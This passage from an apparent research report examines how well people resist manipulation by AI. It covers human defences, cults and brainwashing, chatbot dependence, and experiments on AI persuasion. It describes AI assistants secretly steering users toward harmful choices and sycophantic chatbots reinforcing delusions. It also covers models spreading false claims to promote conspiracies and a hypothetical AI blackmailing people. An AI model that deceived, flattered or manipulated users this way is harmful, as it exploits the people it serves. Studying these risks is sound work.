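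He also doubts that such an AI could get people to do what it wanted. He imagines the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, trying to get a cat into its carrier. Hawking was vastly more intelligent than a cat, but he couldn't have talked it into going. Albert Einstein could have picked the cat up, but that would have been a contest of strength, and the cat might have resisted successfully. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) repeats the argument nearly ten years later.

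*Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, answers that an AI could hire someone to move the cat or, given enough time, train it with rewards. MIRI adds that people are easier than cats to influence through words, because people act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning. This makes it possible to hire people or blackmail them by email.

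The cat is immune to arguments because it doesn't understand them, but it can still be lured with food. An owner can put its dinner in the carrier every evening for a week and then close the door. The owner can do this without thinking like a cat, just by noticing what it eats. Cegłowski warns that a much more intelligent being might be unable to think like a human, just as people can't think like cats, but that wouldn't necessarily stop it from manipulating us. If anything, the cat's stubbornness makes the job easier, because the owner can rely on it to resist being pushed and to come for its dinner.

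Stubborn people can be just as predictable. Once an AI notices that someone always does the opposite of what it recommends, it can steer her as easily as someone who always obeys. Someone who refuses every suggestion is harder to move, but refusing doesn't protect her from a manipulator who wants her to do nothing. People who distrust arguments may also respond to kindness. In the trust game described earlier, the adversary got investors to send it more money by repaying them generously, without ever arguing with them.

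### Choosing at random

Randomness works differently from stubbornness, because it leaves a manipulator with nothing to predict. Game theorists often illustrate this with a game called matching pennies. Ann and Ben each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails and then show it. Ann wins a euro if the coins match, and Ben wins one if they don't.

If Ben shows heads 60% of the time, Ann can show heads every time and win 60% of the rounds. Over 100 rounds she would expect to gain 20 euros. In general, if Ben shows heads with probability p, and Ann shows heads with probability q, her chance of winning is:

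pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

When p is one half, this equals one half whatever the value of q, so no strategy gives Ann an advantage, even if Ben tells her exactly what his strategy is. Choosing between options with fixed probabilities is called a mixed strategy.

Ben has to show heads half the time, and each choice also has to be independent of everything that has happened before. If he alternates between heads and tails, he shows each equally often, but Ann will soon notice the pattern and win every round.

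### How well people randomise

People find it hard to act randomly. In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Labs, built a machine that played a version of matching pennies against people, using patterns in their past choices to predict the next one. His colleague Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, then built a simpler machine. Shannon's machine distinguished eight situations, based on whether the player had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether the player had switched sides between them. For each situation, it recorded whether the player had switched or stayed the last two times that situation came up. If the player had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted the player would do it again. Otherwise, it chose at random. Both machines won more often than they lost.

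More recent experiments suggest that people can be more random when competition gives them a reason to be. *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement* (Sundvall and Dyson, 2022) discusses earlier work in which Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu found that people playing a two-choice game against each other came noticeably closer to randomness than people simply asked to produce a random sequence. However, many players still tend to repeat a choice that has just won and abandon one that has just lost.

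Sundvall and Dyson tested 80 people at rock-paper-scissors in two experiments. In half of the rounds, the opponent was a computer that chose at random, so no strategy could beat it. As a group, the participants also played almost randomly, and the result of one round had no clear effect on their next choice. They slightly favoured rock, which they chose about 36% of the time in the second experiment. An opponent who always played paper would have had a very small advantage, winning about 36 rounds in every 100 and losing 32.

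Individuals played less randomly than the group as a whole, because different people's habits partly cancelled out in the average. In each set of 90 rounds, only 7 to 11 of the 40 participants showed no significant habit after a win, a loss or a draw. Some of the others probably showed a habit by chance, since roughly three in ten perfectly random players would fail at least one of the nine tests for habits. But most participants failed at least one, so many must have had real habits that an opponent could have learned.

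The computer also wasn't trying to exploit anyone. The experiments show that people can play almost randomly as a group, but not that they could keep doing so against a program like Shannon's, let alone a modern one. Someone who needs to be unpredictable would do better to flip a real coin than to try to choose randomly.

### What a coin costs

Tossing a coin before every choice would have defeated the adversaries in the two-option reward task. The player would have picked the target with probability one half each time, and no schedule of rewards could have changed that, however intelligent the program that designed it. Over 100 choices, more than 95% of players who did this would have picked the target between 40 and 60 times.

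Tossing a coin would have barely reduced the player's rewards in that task, because each option had 25. But if one option had 40 rewards and the other 10, a coin tosser would still find only 25 on average, while someone who learned to stay with the better option would find 40.

Sundvall and Dyson's experiments contain a similar example of how randomness protects people from bad patterns but also stops them from using good ones. In the other half of the rounds, the computer followed a simple rule 70% of the time. A player who knew the rule could have won about 80% of these rounds, but participants won nearly half. Those who failed to learn the rule played more or less at random and won only about a third.

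Coin tossing is a poor defence when the manipulator wants one particular action. A bank clerk who tossed a coin over every invoice would pay half of the false ones and refuse half of the real ones. The fraudster couldn't raise his success rate above 50%, but 50% would still be a very good result for him. In matching pennies, Ben loses only when Ann predicts his choice, whereas the clerk loses whenever she pays a false invoice, even if the fraudster couldn't predict that she would.

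Ordinary human noise protects people less than tossing a coin does. In the earlier logistic example, a push still raised a noisy but undecided person's chance of agreeing from 50% to 55%. Only someone who paid no attention at all to the options would be impossible to push. Even a perfect coin doesn't help if the manipulator chooses the two options the person is tossing for.

The clerk loses less by randomising her checks than by randomising her payments. Suppose she has time to telephone the supplier about only one invoice in five. If she skips the calls on Friday afternoons, a fraudster can learn to send his invoices then. If she rolls a die to decide which suppliers to call, he can't find a safe time. Suppose he gains €1,000 from each false invoice she pays and loses €10,000 each time she catches him. He then loses an average of €1,200 per attempt (0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 10,000). But if he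 is abroad and loses nothing when caught, random checks will stop only a fifth of his invoices, and he will keep sending them.

### Choosing a defence

The table compares the three defences.

| Defence | Works against | Fails against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibly ignoring threats | Threats that are costly to carry out | Cheap threats, warnings, bribes and lies | The threatener may carry out the threat anyway |
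| Ignoring arguments | Clever cases for false claims | Rewards, flattery and false authorities | Rejecting true claims too |
| Choosing at random | Attempts to predict or steer choices between similar options | Repeated requests and control of the options | Ignoring real differences between the options |

A manipulator who can see which defence someone uses can switch to a method that the defence doesn't cover. If a clerk ignores threats, a fraudster can send her a plausible argument, and if she distrusts arguments, he can spend a month being helpful. She couldn't ignore all threats, arguments and kindness and still do her job.

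A person is better off being unreasonable about only a few things. For example, she could refuse to change a supplier's bank details based on an email, however good the explanation. She would occasionally have to make a phone call, but she could still listen to arguments about everything else. The rule helps only if she chooses it before the fraudster writes to her. People's ordinary inconsistency doesn't reliably protect them, because they may be stubborn about masks but easily persuaded about money.

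## Do bodies and social ties protect people?

Social ties protect people from manipulation more than having a body does. They help mainly because a person can check with friends, relatives or colleagues before acting. Intensive recruiters have won over few people who could go home afterwards, and even captors who controlled nearly everything in their prisoners' lives seem to have converted few of them. Social ties offer less protection when a manipulator isolates someone or designs the surroundings she relies on.

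### Thinking outside the head

Cognitive scientists once treated thinking mainly as the brain processing the information it receives. Researchers who study embodied cognition argue that the rest of the body also takes part in thinking. For example, someone doing a jigsaw turns a piece in her hand because that is easier than imagining it turned. On the embedded view, people also rely on their surroundings, as when a man hangs his jacket on the bathroom door to remind himself to dress smartly.

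The extended view counts some of these aids as parts of the mind. In its standard example, which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers introduced in 1998, a man named Otto has a poor memory and uses a notebook to look up what other people would remember, so they count the notebook as part of his mind. In their *Introduction* to a collection of papers on the harms of such dependence, Spurrett, Colombetti and Sutton (2025) treat the extended view as a radical version of the more widely shared idea that bodies, objects and social practices all help people think and feel.

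These views suggest an argument that people can resist manipulation. A bank clerk's decision about an invoice depends partly on the checklist on her desk, the colleague beside her and her habit of paying suppliers on Thursdays. An AI that can only send her emails doesn't control any of these.

Social ties also make "hacking" a questionable metaphor. In Justice Everywhere's *“Hackable” Humans and the Need for Philosophy*, the philosopher Fay Niker responds to an interview in which Harari repeated his claim that people are hackable and said that they need an antivirus for the brain. Niker objects that this treats people as isolated individuals who would be rational and independent if they could keep intruders out. She thinks it is more promising to study how people's ability to act depends on their social surroundings. If it does, an antivirus has no clear boundary to protect, because other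 people's influence is part of how a person thinks.

But Niker accepts that people were always vulnerable to something like hacking, and that some organisations now have the knowledge and means to do it. She calls this a political crisis because it concerns who holds that power. Her argument therefore gives no reason to expect manipulators to fail. If a person's judgement depends partly on her friends, they may correct her mistakes, but a manipulator may also reach her through them.

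### Checking sources and claims

The case for social resistance comes from research on how people decide what to believe. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) argues that people evolved mental mechanisms for avoiding misinformation from others. On this account, people gain a great deal from communication, but speakers often benefit from misleading their listeners. If listeners had believed everything, speakers would have gained so much from lying that listening would have stopped being worthwhile.

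People can be vigilant about the source of a claim or about its content. A good source is competent and well-meaning, and the same person can be a good source on one topic but not on another. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, whom one can trust about Japanese prints except when she is selling one. People check content by comparing it with what they already believe, which takes little effort because understanding a sentence already brings some of the relevant beliefs to mind.

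People seem less likely to believe a statement before checking it when its falsity would matter. In an older experiment by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, participants read statements such as "A Monishna is a star", supposedly about words in the Hopi language, and then saw whether each was true or false. When he distracted them as they saw this, they tended to remember false statements as true. This suggested that people believe first and check later, but nothing in the participants' lives depended on what a Monishna was. In 2005 Uri Hasson and colleagues used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and the automatic acceptance disappeared.

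By age three, children prefer informants who are kind and who have been right before, and by four they can predict that a dishonest person will give false information. Groups add another check. People look mainly for reasons that support their own view but are more critical of other people's arguments, so when people who disagree both want the right answer, each can find the faults in the other's case.

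The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who worked on that paper, later reviewed the evidence from psychology in *How Gullible Are We?* (2017) and concluded that the long tradition of treating people as highly gullible is wrong. *Not Born Yesterday* (Mercier, 2020) added that nearly all attempts at mass persuasion by religious leaders, politicians and advertisers fail.

Trusting people aren't necessarily easy targets either. Harkness (2020), in an article about the book, describes experiments by the social scientist Toshio Yamagishi in which the most trusting participants were also the best at judging whom to trust. They may have learned from occasional betrayals, as Harkness suggests, or people who judge others well may trust more because it is less risky for them.

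*Book Review*, a review of the book on the blog Traditions of Conflict, accepts that writers have greatly exaggerated people's gullibility but doubts that vigilance makes deception rare. That seems right. The failure of mass persuasion is also weak evidence that a chatbot would fail too, because a chatbot, unlike a poster or a speech that gives everyone the same message, can find out why someone is sceptical and answer her objections.

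Vigilance also has gaps that a machine could exploit. People check a claim's content against what they already believe, so a fake invoice that copies last month's real one can get through. They also check its source, which works partly through reputation. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, argues that people mostly tell the truth because their listeners would catch and punish lies. A program that contacts millions of strangers, each under a different name, has no reputation to lose, so it lacks the deterrent faced by someone who has to go on living among the people she lies to.

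### A weekend with the Moonies

The Unification Church, a new religion founded by the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon, is a good test of intensive persuasion. In the 1970s many people believed that it brainwashed its members, known as Moonies. Some parents paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they gave up the faith.

The sociologist Eileen Barker followed more than a thousand people who attended the church's residential workshops in the London area in 1979. *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower* (Barker, 2011) reports that 90% of them did not join, and that most who did left of their own accord within two years. A review of her 1984 book in The Spectator (1984) puts full-time membership after two years at 4% of those who attended.

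The recruiters tried hard. They showered guests with attention and never left them alone. Barker was told in Liverpool that she had a beautiful nose. The Spectator's reviewer concluded, "These methods work a bit, but not very well."

The psychiatrist Marc Galanter found similar figures in the United States. For *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980), he gave psychological tests to people attending a 21-day series of workshops. After the first two days, 71% left. Those who stayed felt closer to the group and accepted more of its beliefs. The 9% who eventually joined believed as much and felt as close to the group as the people who dropped out late, but they had weaker personal ties outside it.

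This is the most direct evidence that social ties protect people, because it suggests that some guests found the church convincing but still went home to people they were close to. But Barker gives the size of Galanter's study as 104 people, so only about nine joined. The study was also observational, and people with few friends may differ in other ways, such as being lonelier or more willing to move.

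Barker's figures show that people could resist the church's techniques and that the effects could be reversed, but not that the techniques had no effect. Hardly anyone would have given up a career to sell flowers for Moon without meeting his followers, so a 10% success rate is a large increase from almost zero. The guests had volunteered, which probably made them more receptive than the general public. But the church was asking for far more than most manipulators need. For a fraudster who wants a single payment from each target, a 10% success rate would be very good.

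Former members' accounts are an unreliable guide to what happened to them. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, reviewed research which repeatedly found that people who had been deprogrammed condemned their old movement much more than people who had left on their own. Supporters of the brainwashing theory relied heavily on the accounts of deprogrammed people. People's stories about joining and leaving also became more selective over time, much as participants in the choice blindness experiments gave reasons for choices they hadn't made.

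### Prisoners in Korea and China

During the Korean War, Chinese captors tried to convert captured soldiers to communism. Unlike guests at a workshop, these soldiers could not leave. Americans began to fear a new weapon called "brainwashing", a word the journalist Edward Hunter had introduced into English from a Chinese phrase for cleansing the mind.

The psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed American prisoners on their release in 1953. *Coercive Persuasion* (Schein, Schneier and Barker, 1961) reports his conclusion that the indoctrination had not been very effective. Only 21 of the more than 4,000 American survivors chose to stay in China. The captors were much better at breaking up the prisoners' social groups, which got many men to collaborate, mostly without changing their political beliefs.

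The cases of American civilians held in Chinese prisons looked more alarming. After three to five years and brutal treatment, some came home saying they had been spies who deserved their punishment, although there was no evidence that they had spied. Nearly all the civilians in the group that Schein and colleagues studied had reportedly made damaging confessions, but only a small percentage seemed to have become communists. The researchers interviewed only fifteen people, chosen because they had felt the full force of the programme, so the study can't show how often the programme succeeded.

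The historian Rebecca Lemov takes brainwashing more seriously. In Harvard Gazette's *Brainwashing?* (2025), she argues that it works on emotions more than on ideas, so intelligence doesn't protect against it. She discusses Patty Hearst, an heiress who was kidnapped by left-wing radicals in the 1970s and later helped them rob a bank. Hearst said that she had "accommodated" her thoughts to her captors'. In Publishers Weekly's *Your Mind Is Not Your Own* (2025), Lemov says that lectures bored prisoners in the Korean camps, and that making them keep journals about their families and troubles worked better. This fits the finding that people move further towards a false record of their opinions when they argue for it.

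The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the captors wanted several things. CIA's *Review Coercive Persuasion* notes that thought reform made it very hard for a prisoner to avoid some sort of confession, but the extent to which he had to accept thought reform's message against his will remained in dispute. On Armstrong's scale, the captors were good at getting prisoners to take particular actions and much worse at changing their values.

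AI Impacts suggested comparing any ceiling on manipulation with the most effective human brainwashing. The prison evidence suggests that the ceiling for lasting conversion is low, even when captors control food, sleep and company. This evidence is only a rough guide to what an AI could do. A chatbot has none of those physical powers, but the captors had only a limited number of guards and instructors, and their prisoners had good reason to see them as enemies. People usually start using a chatbot because they want its help.

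### Surroundings that work for someone else

People who depend on their surroundings are vulnerable to whoever arranges those surroundings. The philosopher Jan Slaby makes this point about emotions in *Mind Invasion* (2016). He describes an intern who joins a large company and gradually learns when to show enthusiasm, how to talk to superiors and which feelings to hide, such as fear and insecurity. After a few years this feels natural, and she helps to train the next intern. Slaby complains that philosophers usually imagine instead a user who picks up a tool for her own purposes, such as someone who plays music to cheer herself up.

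Slaby calls this mind invasion if it goes against a person's earlier outlook and harms her in the long run. He still uses the word "hack" for it, because companies design the atmosphere to win their employees' loyalty. So someone can reject the view of people as isolated individuals, as Niker does, and still find the metaphor useful. Slaby's workplace is only an illustration, and he doesn't estimate how many interns change in this way or how many resign.

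Timms and Spurrett's *Hostile Scaffolding* defines scaffolding as anything outside a person that changes the mental demands of a task, such as a calendar or a map. Scaffolding is hostile if it works against that person's interests and serves someone else's. The paper's main example is the slot machine. On early mechanical machines, players could get a fair idea of the odds by watching the reels. On later ones, a random number generator picks the result from a hidden "virtual" reel, and the visible reels only display it.

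Suppose a slot machine has three visible reels, each with 22 positions, one of which shows the jackpot symbol. A player who counts them will put the chance of a jackpot at 1 in 22³, or about 1 in 10,600. But if the machine picks each reel's stop from a virtual reel with 64 positions, only one of which leads to the jackpot symbol, the true chance is 1 in 64³, or about 1 in 262,000. The designer can also assign twelve of the 64 positions to the blanks on either side of the symbol. On each reel, the symbol then stops just above or below the winning line on 19% of spins, compared with 9% if all 22 visible positions were equally likely. The player sees more near misses even though her chance of winning is much smaller, so careful observation makes her estimate worse.

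Casinos have also used feedback. One company's system estimated from a customer's history how much she could lose before she gave up, and sent an employee with vouchers shortly before that point. This backfired because the most valuable customers disliked the interruption, so casinos switched to adding credits directly to the machine. The designers only needed to notice when a gambler was about to leave, not predict her whole evening.

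The philosopher Kim Sterelny argued that such exploitation would usually fail when people share a resource. Somebody who wanted to mislead one passenger by altering an underground map would have to change copies all over the network, and other passengers would notice. Timms and Spurrett agree about maps, but reply that a casino controls the whole building, watches each player and profits from anyone who walks in. They add that phones now give app designers similar control without a building.

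Sterelny's point helps explain why private conversations with a chatbot are risky. Thousands of people see the same map, so one passenger's complaint can correct it for everyone, but a chatbot can give each user a different answer that nobody else reads.

Manipulators often isolate their targets from other people. Evan Stark, the sociologist who did most to develop the idea of coercive control in abusive relationships, counted isolation among its main tactics. Lemov describes a similar step in brainwashing, called milieu control, in which all of a person's information comes from a few approved sources. An extreme case is Jonestown, the settlement in the Guyanese jungle where the preacher Jim Jones and more than 900 of his followers died in 1978. Barker notes that the group had rehearsed the mass suicide several times. But nearly 300 of the dead were under seventeen, and some people were shot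 while trying to escape, so persuasion doesn't explain all the deaths.

The fact that manipulators cut people's social ties suggests that those ties give some protection. But the same examples also show how much harm a group can do once it has replaced a person's other ties.

### What a body is good for

Writers who stress embodiment sometimes treat the body as a general defence, but its parts do different jobs.

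Fatigue protects people mainly from human manipulators. A human recruiter needs sleep and can talk to only a few people at a time, which limits how many a movement can pursue. Those limits don't apply to a program. The target's own fatigue may end a conversation, but it also weakens her resistance. The Hungarian cardinal József Mindszenty, who confessed to invented crimes in the 1940s, said his captors had deprived him of sleep.

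Physical distance protects people more. The workshops worked only on people who came, and most guests escaped by going home. A chatbot can't lock a door or keep anyone awake, so its user can always put down the phone, but she takes the phone home with her. Distance protects her better when the harmful act requires her to go somewhere. If a bank makes customers come to a branch to transfer their savings, they have time to reconsider on the way, and a cashier might ask questions.

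Meeting face to face helps because it is hard to fake an identity in front of someone who knows the real person, and because a friend can notice that someone has stopped eating or going out. It does not help by letting people see through liars. Sperber and colleagues review evidence that even trained observers find it hard to detect lies from someone's behaviour, including when the liars are three years old. People also form an impression of a stranger's trustworthiness after seeing a face for a tenth of a second, which is too little time for a careful check.

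Other claims about the body have much less support. Lemov recommends paying attention to gut feelings when a group or website tries to draw someone in. This may be good advice, but she gives no evidence that it works, and fraudsters often rely on gut feelings such as fear. Embodied cognition also doesn't imply that a machine needs a body to understand people well enough to influence them. The reward schedules described earlier steered people without any understanding of what it is like to have a body.

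### Leaning on a chatbot

Research on emotional reliance on chatbots falls into three kinds that support different conclusions: controlled studies, usage data and case reports.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran one of the largest controlled studies, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks through text or one of two voices, and to have different kinds of conversation. People who used it more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and socialized less with other people. But participants chose how long to spend, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Everyone used a chatbot, so the study can't show whether they would have been better off without one.

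Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to social protection in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In one experiment, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or was less agreeable. Those whose chatbot took their side became more convinced that they were right, less willing to repair the relationship, and more trusting of the chatbot. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so this is good evidence that the chatbot's agreement caused the differences, but they measured what people said they would do, not whether they lost any friends.

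OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in roughly one in 1,300. These figures don't measure how often a chatbot caused the problem, because some people with psychosis would have been ill anyway, and a conversation with the potential to mislead may not have misled anyone.

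Case reports show what can happen, but not how often. *"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot reassured her, "You're not crazy." She had also gone without sleep and was taking prescribed stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis, so the chatbot may have reinforced the delusion without starting it.

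Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported another case in The New York Times in 2025. Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking with ChatGPT and became convinced that he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. He asked it for a reality check more than fifty times, and it kept reassuring him. He stopped believing in the discovery when he described it to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly not real.

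Brooks was vigilant by ordinary standards, since he kept asking whether he was wrong, but he made the mistake of asking the source he was trying to check. None of this research shows that chatbots isolate people as deliberately as an abuser does. But a chatbot that is always available and always agrees could still isolate people somewhat by making human company seem less rewarding.

### When friends ask the same chatbot

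Checking a claim with other people works best when they formed their views independently. Sperber and colleagues point out that a widely shared belief is good evidence only if people came to hold it separately. They suspect that people notice shared sources when these are obvious, as they often are in face-to-face conversation, but overlook them when information spreads through a whole population.

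Suppose a woman asks three friends about an investment that is a scam. Each friend, thinking alone, would spot 80% of scams, and so would an honest chatbot. But the friends may simply repeat what the chatbot tells them. The table shows how often all three would miss the scam.

| How the friends decide | Honest chatbot | Chatbot that promotes this scam |
|---|---|---|
| Each thinks for herself | 0.8% | 0.8% |
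| Each repeats the chatbot's answer half the time | 4.4% | 21.6% |
| All repeat the chatbot's answer | 20% | 100% |

If three friends all repeat a chatbot's answer, the woman learns no more from them than from one, even when the chatbot is honest. If it is dishonest, asking them could leave her worse off than asking nobody, because three people she trusts would seem to confirm its answer. A manipulator therefore wouldn't have to cut her off from her friends.

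Something similar could already happen with newspapers and search engines. Sperber and colleagues observed in 2010 that people used Google's rankings to judge what was reliable without knowing how Google produced them. But a search offered pages by different authors, which a careful reader could compare. A chatbot often combines its sources into one answer, and a friend who repeats that answer in her own words may not mention where she got it.

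The danger depends on how often friends defer to chatbots and how similar the chatbots' mistakes are. Brooks escaped by asking a rival company's model, but two models trained on mostly the same text may share many errors. Friends can also know things that no chatbot told them. One may know that the woman can't afford to lose the money, and another may have met the man selling the investment. She can learn more by asking them how they know what they tell her. Checking directly can be even better, as when a clerk with a suspicious invoice phones the supplier on a number from her own records.

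## How well do today's AI systems change what people think and do?

In a single text conversation, today's best AI systems change people's opinions more than trained human persuaders do, and they can also get people to sign petitions and give to charity. But most of the change in opinion disappears within months, and a chatbot that inserted its arguments into conversations during eight weeks of everyday use had almost no effect. The systems seem to change opinions mainly by making many factual claims, true or false. Using psychological tactics or personal information about the listener adds little.

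### Against debaters and canvassers

The strongest evidence comes from four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether they were chatting with an AI or a human. A comparison group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

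The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, because the best debaters, canvassers and tournament winners could earn prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose which policies everyone would argue about.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Rise in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
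| 56 elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the policies | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made about 54% more checkable claims per conversation but did not become significantly more persuasive.

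The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. This suggests that the AI was more persuasive because it gave people more information, rather than because it understood them better.

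The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting each participant give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI got more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

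All of this happened in text between strangers, which suits a language model. Canvassers may be more persuasive face to face, and people trust a friend or a family doctor more than a stranger.

### Training, facts and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study published in *Science*, looked at what makes a chatbot persuasive. In the study, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The models moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points. The 12-point effect mentioned near the start of this report matches the result for a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, one of the strongest models.

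Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, similar in size but with different later training, were 3.5 points apart.

The researchers also trained models to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat that of a much larger commercial model. Someone with modest resources could therefore build a strong persuader. For commercial models, the same method added only about 0.6 points.

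The researchers also varied the models' instructions. Telling a model to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from research on human persuasion did worse than the simple instruction: appealing to the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, a method that relies on listening and shared experience.

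Fact-checking rated 81% of the claims across all the conversations as accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, and about 30% of their claims were inaccurate.

People's views of politicians seem harder to change than their views on policies. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for one of the two leading candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. Conversations of about six minutes moved support by nearly 4 points out of 100 in the United States, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. That is less than half the average effect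 on policies in the Science study, but more than the effect of a typical video advertisement. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) likewise found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people.

### From opinions to actions

Changing someone's mind is a rather different task from getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. Conversations with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

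The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Telling the AI to provide information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures, adding 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the strategies added 23.7. These effects are fairly similar, so being asked at all may matter more than how the AI asks.

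Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the increase in signing came mainly from people who did. It is easier for an AI to get sympathisers to act than to get opponents to act. This fits the earlier point that a small correction can hold a chaotic system at a state it already tends to visit, but not at an arbitrary one.

Those models argued openly for causes that many people would consider good. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to a dishonest adviser. The researchers gave 233 people made-up decisions about purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. For example, a participant might choose between a suitable fitness tracker, one that cost too much, one with hidden subscription fees and one that probably didn't exist.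 Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with an assistant based on GPT-4o.

| Assistant | Moved to a harmful purchase | Moved to a harmful way of coping |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to help the user | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Secretly promoted a harmful option | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Did the same with a list of psychological tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The purchase figures in the paper's abstract are slightly different, 35.8% for the helpful assistant and 62.3% for the one with a hidden aim, but the gap is still large. Most people who used the manipulative assistants still described them as helpful.

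These are among the largest effects in this research, but the experiment made the assistant unusually hard to resist. The products had no brands, so participants couldn't look them up or rely on past experience. They also chose for an imaginary customer and had no money at stake, so they had little reason to doubt the assistant.

### Reasons or weaknesses?

Chatbots instructed to exploit psychological weaknesses mostly do no better than chatbots without those instructions, which suggests that exploiting such weaknesses isn't the main way chatbots influence people. Sabour and colleagues found that when an assistant already had a hidden aim, giving it a list of tactics added almost nothing to its influence. In purchases, the list also seemed to make the assistant easier to catch, as 29% of users mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% when the assistant had no list.

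The Google DeepMind study described earlier had similar results, with two exceptions. Akbulut and colleagues found that instructions to manipulate made the model better at strengthening people's existing leanings about investments and at reversing their preferences between health supplements. In both cases, people were judging unfamiliar, fictional products. The instructions made no significant difference for public policies, where people had more information to draw on.

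The number of factual claims predicts persuasion much better. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders in the debater experiments, it accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, so false claims apparently helped too. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations, but the experiments can't distinguish between them. Each claim may add a little weight to the case, a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that a particular person finds convincing, or people may treat the length of the list as a sign of a strong case. The first two are fairly reasonable responses to evidence, but the third is a bias that a manipulator could exploit by padding the list.

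Listeners were very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether the listener felt that the persuader had lied (0.05). *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) found something similar in an experiment with more than 200 people. Participants trusted wrong answers from an AI nearly as much as right ones if the explanation sounded like an expert's, with a neutral tone and citations or statistics.

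Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether truth has an advantage in persuasion. They asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that was allowed to lie and argued either for or against the theory. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative than those that argued against them. But the models became far worse at promoting conspiracies when the researchers told them to say only accurate things.

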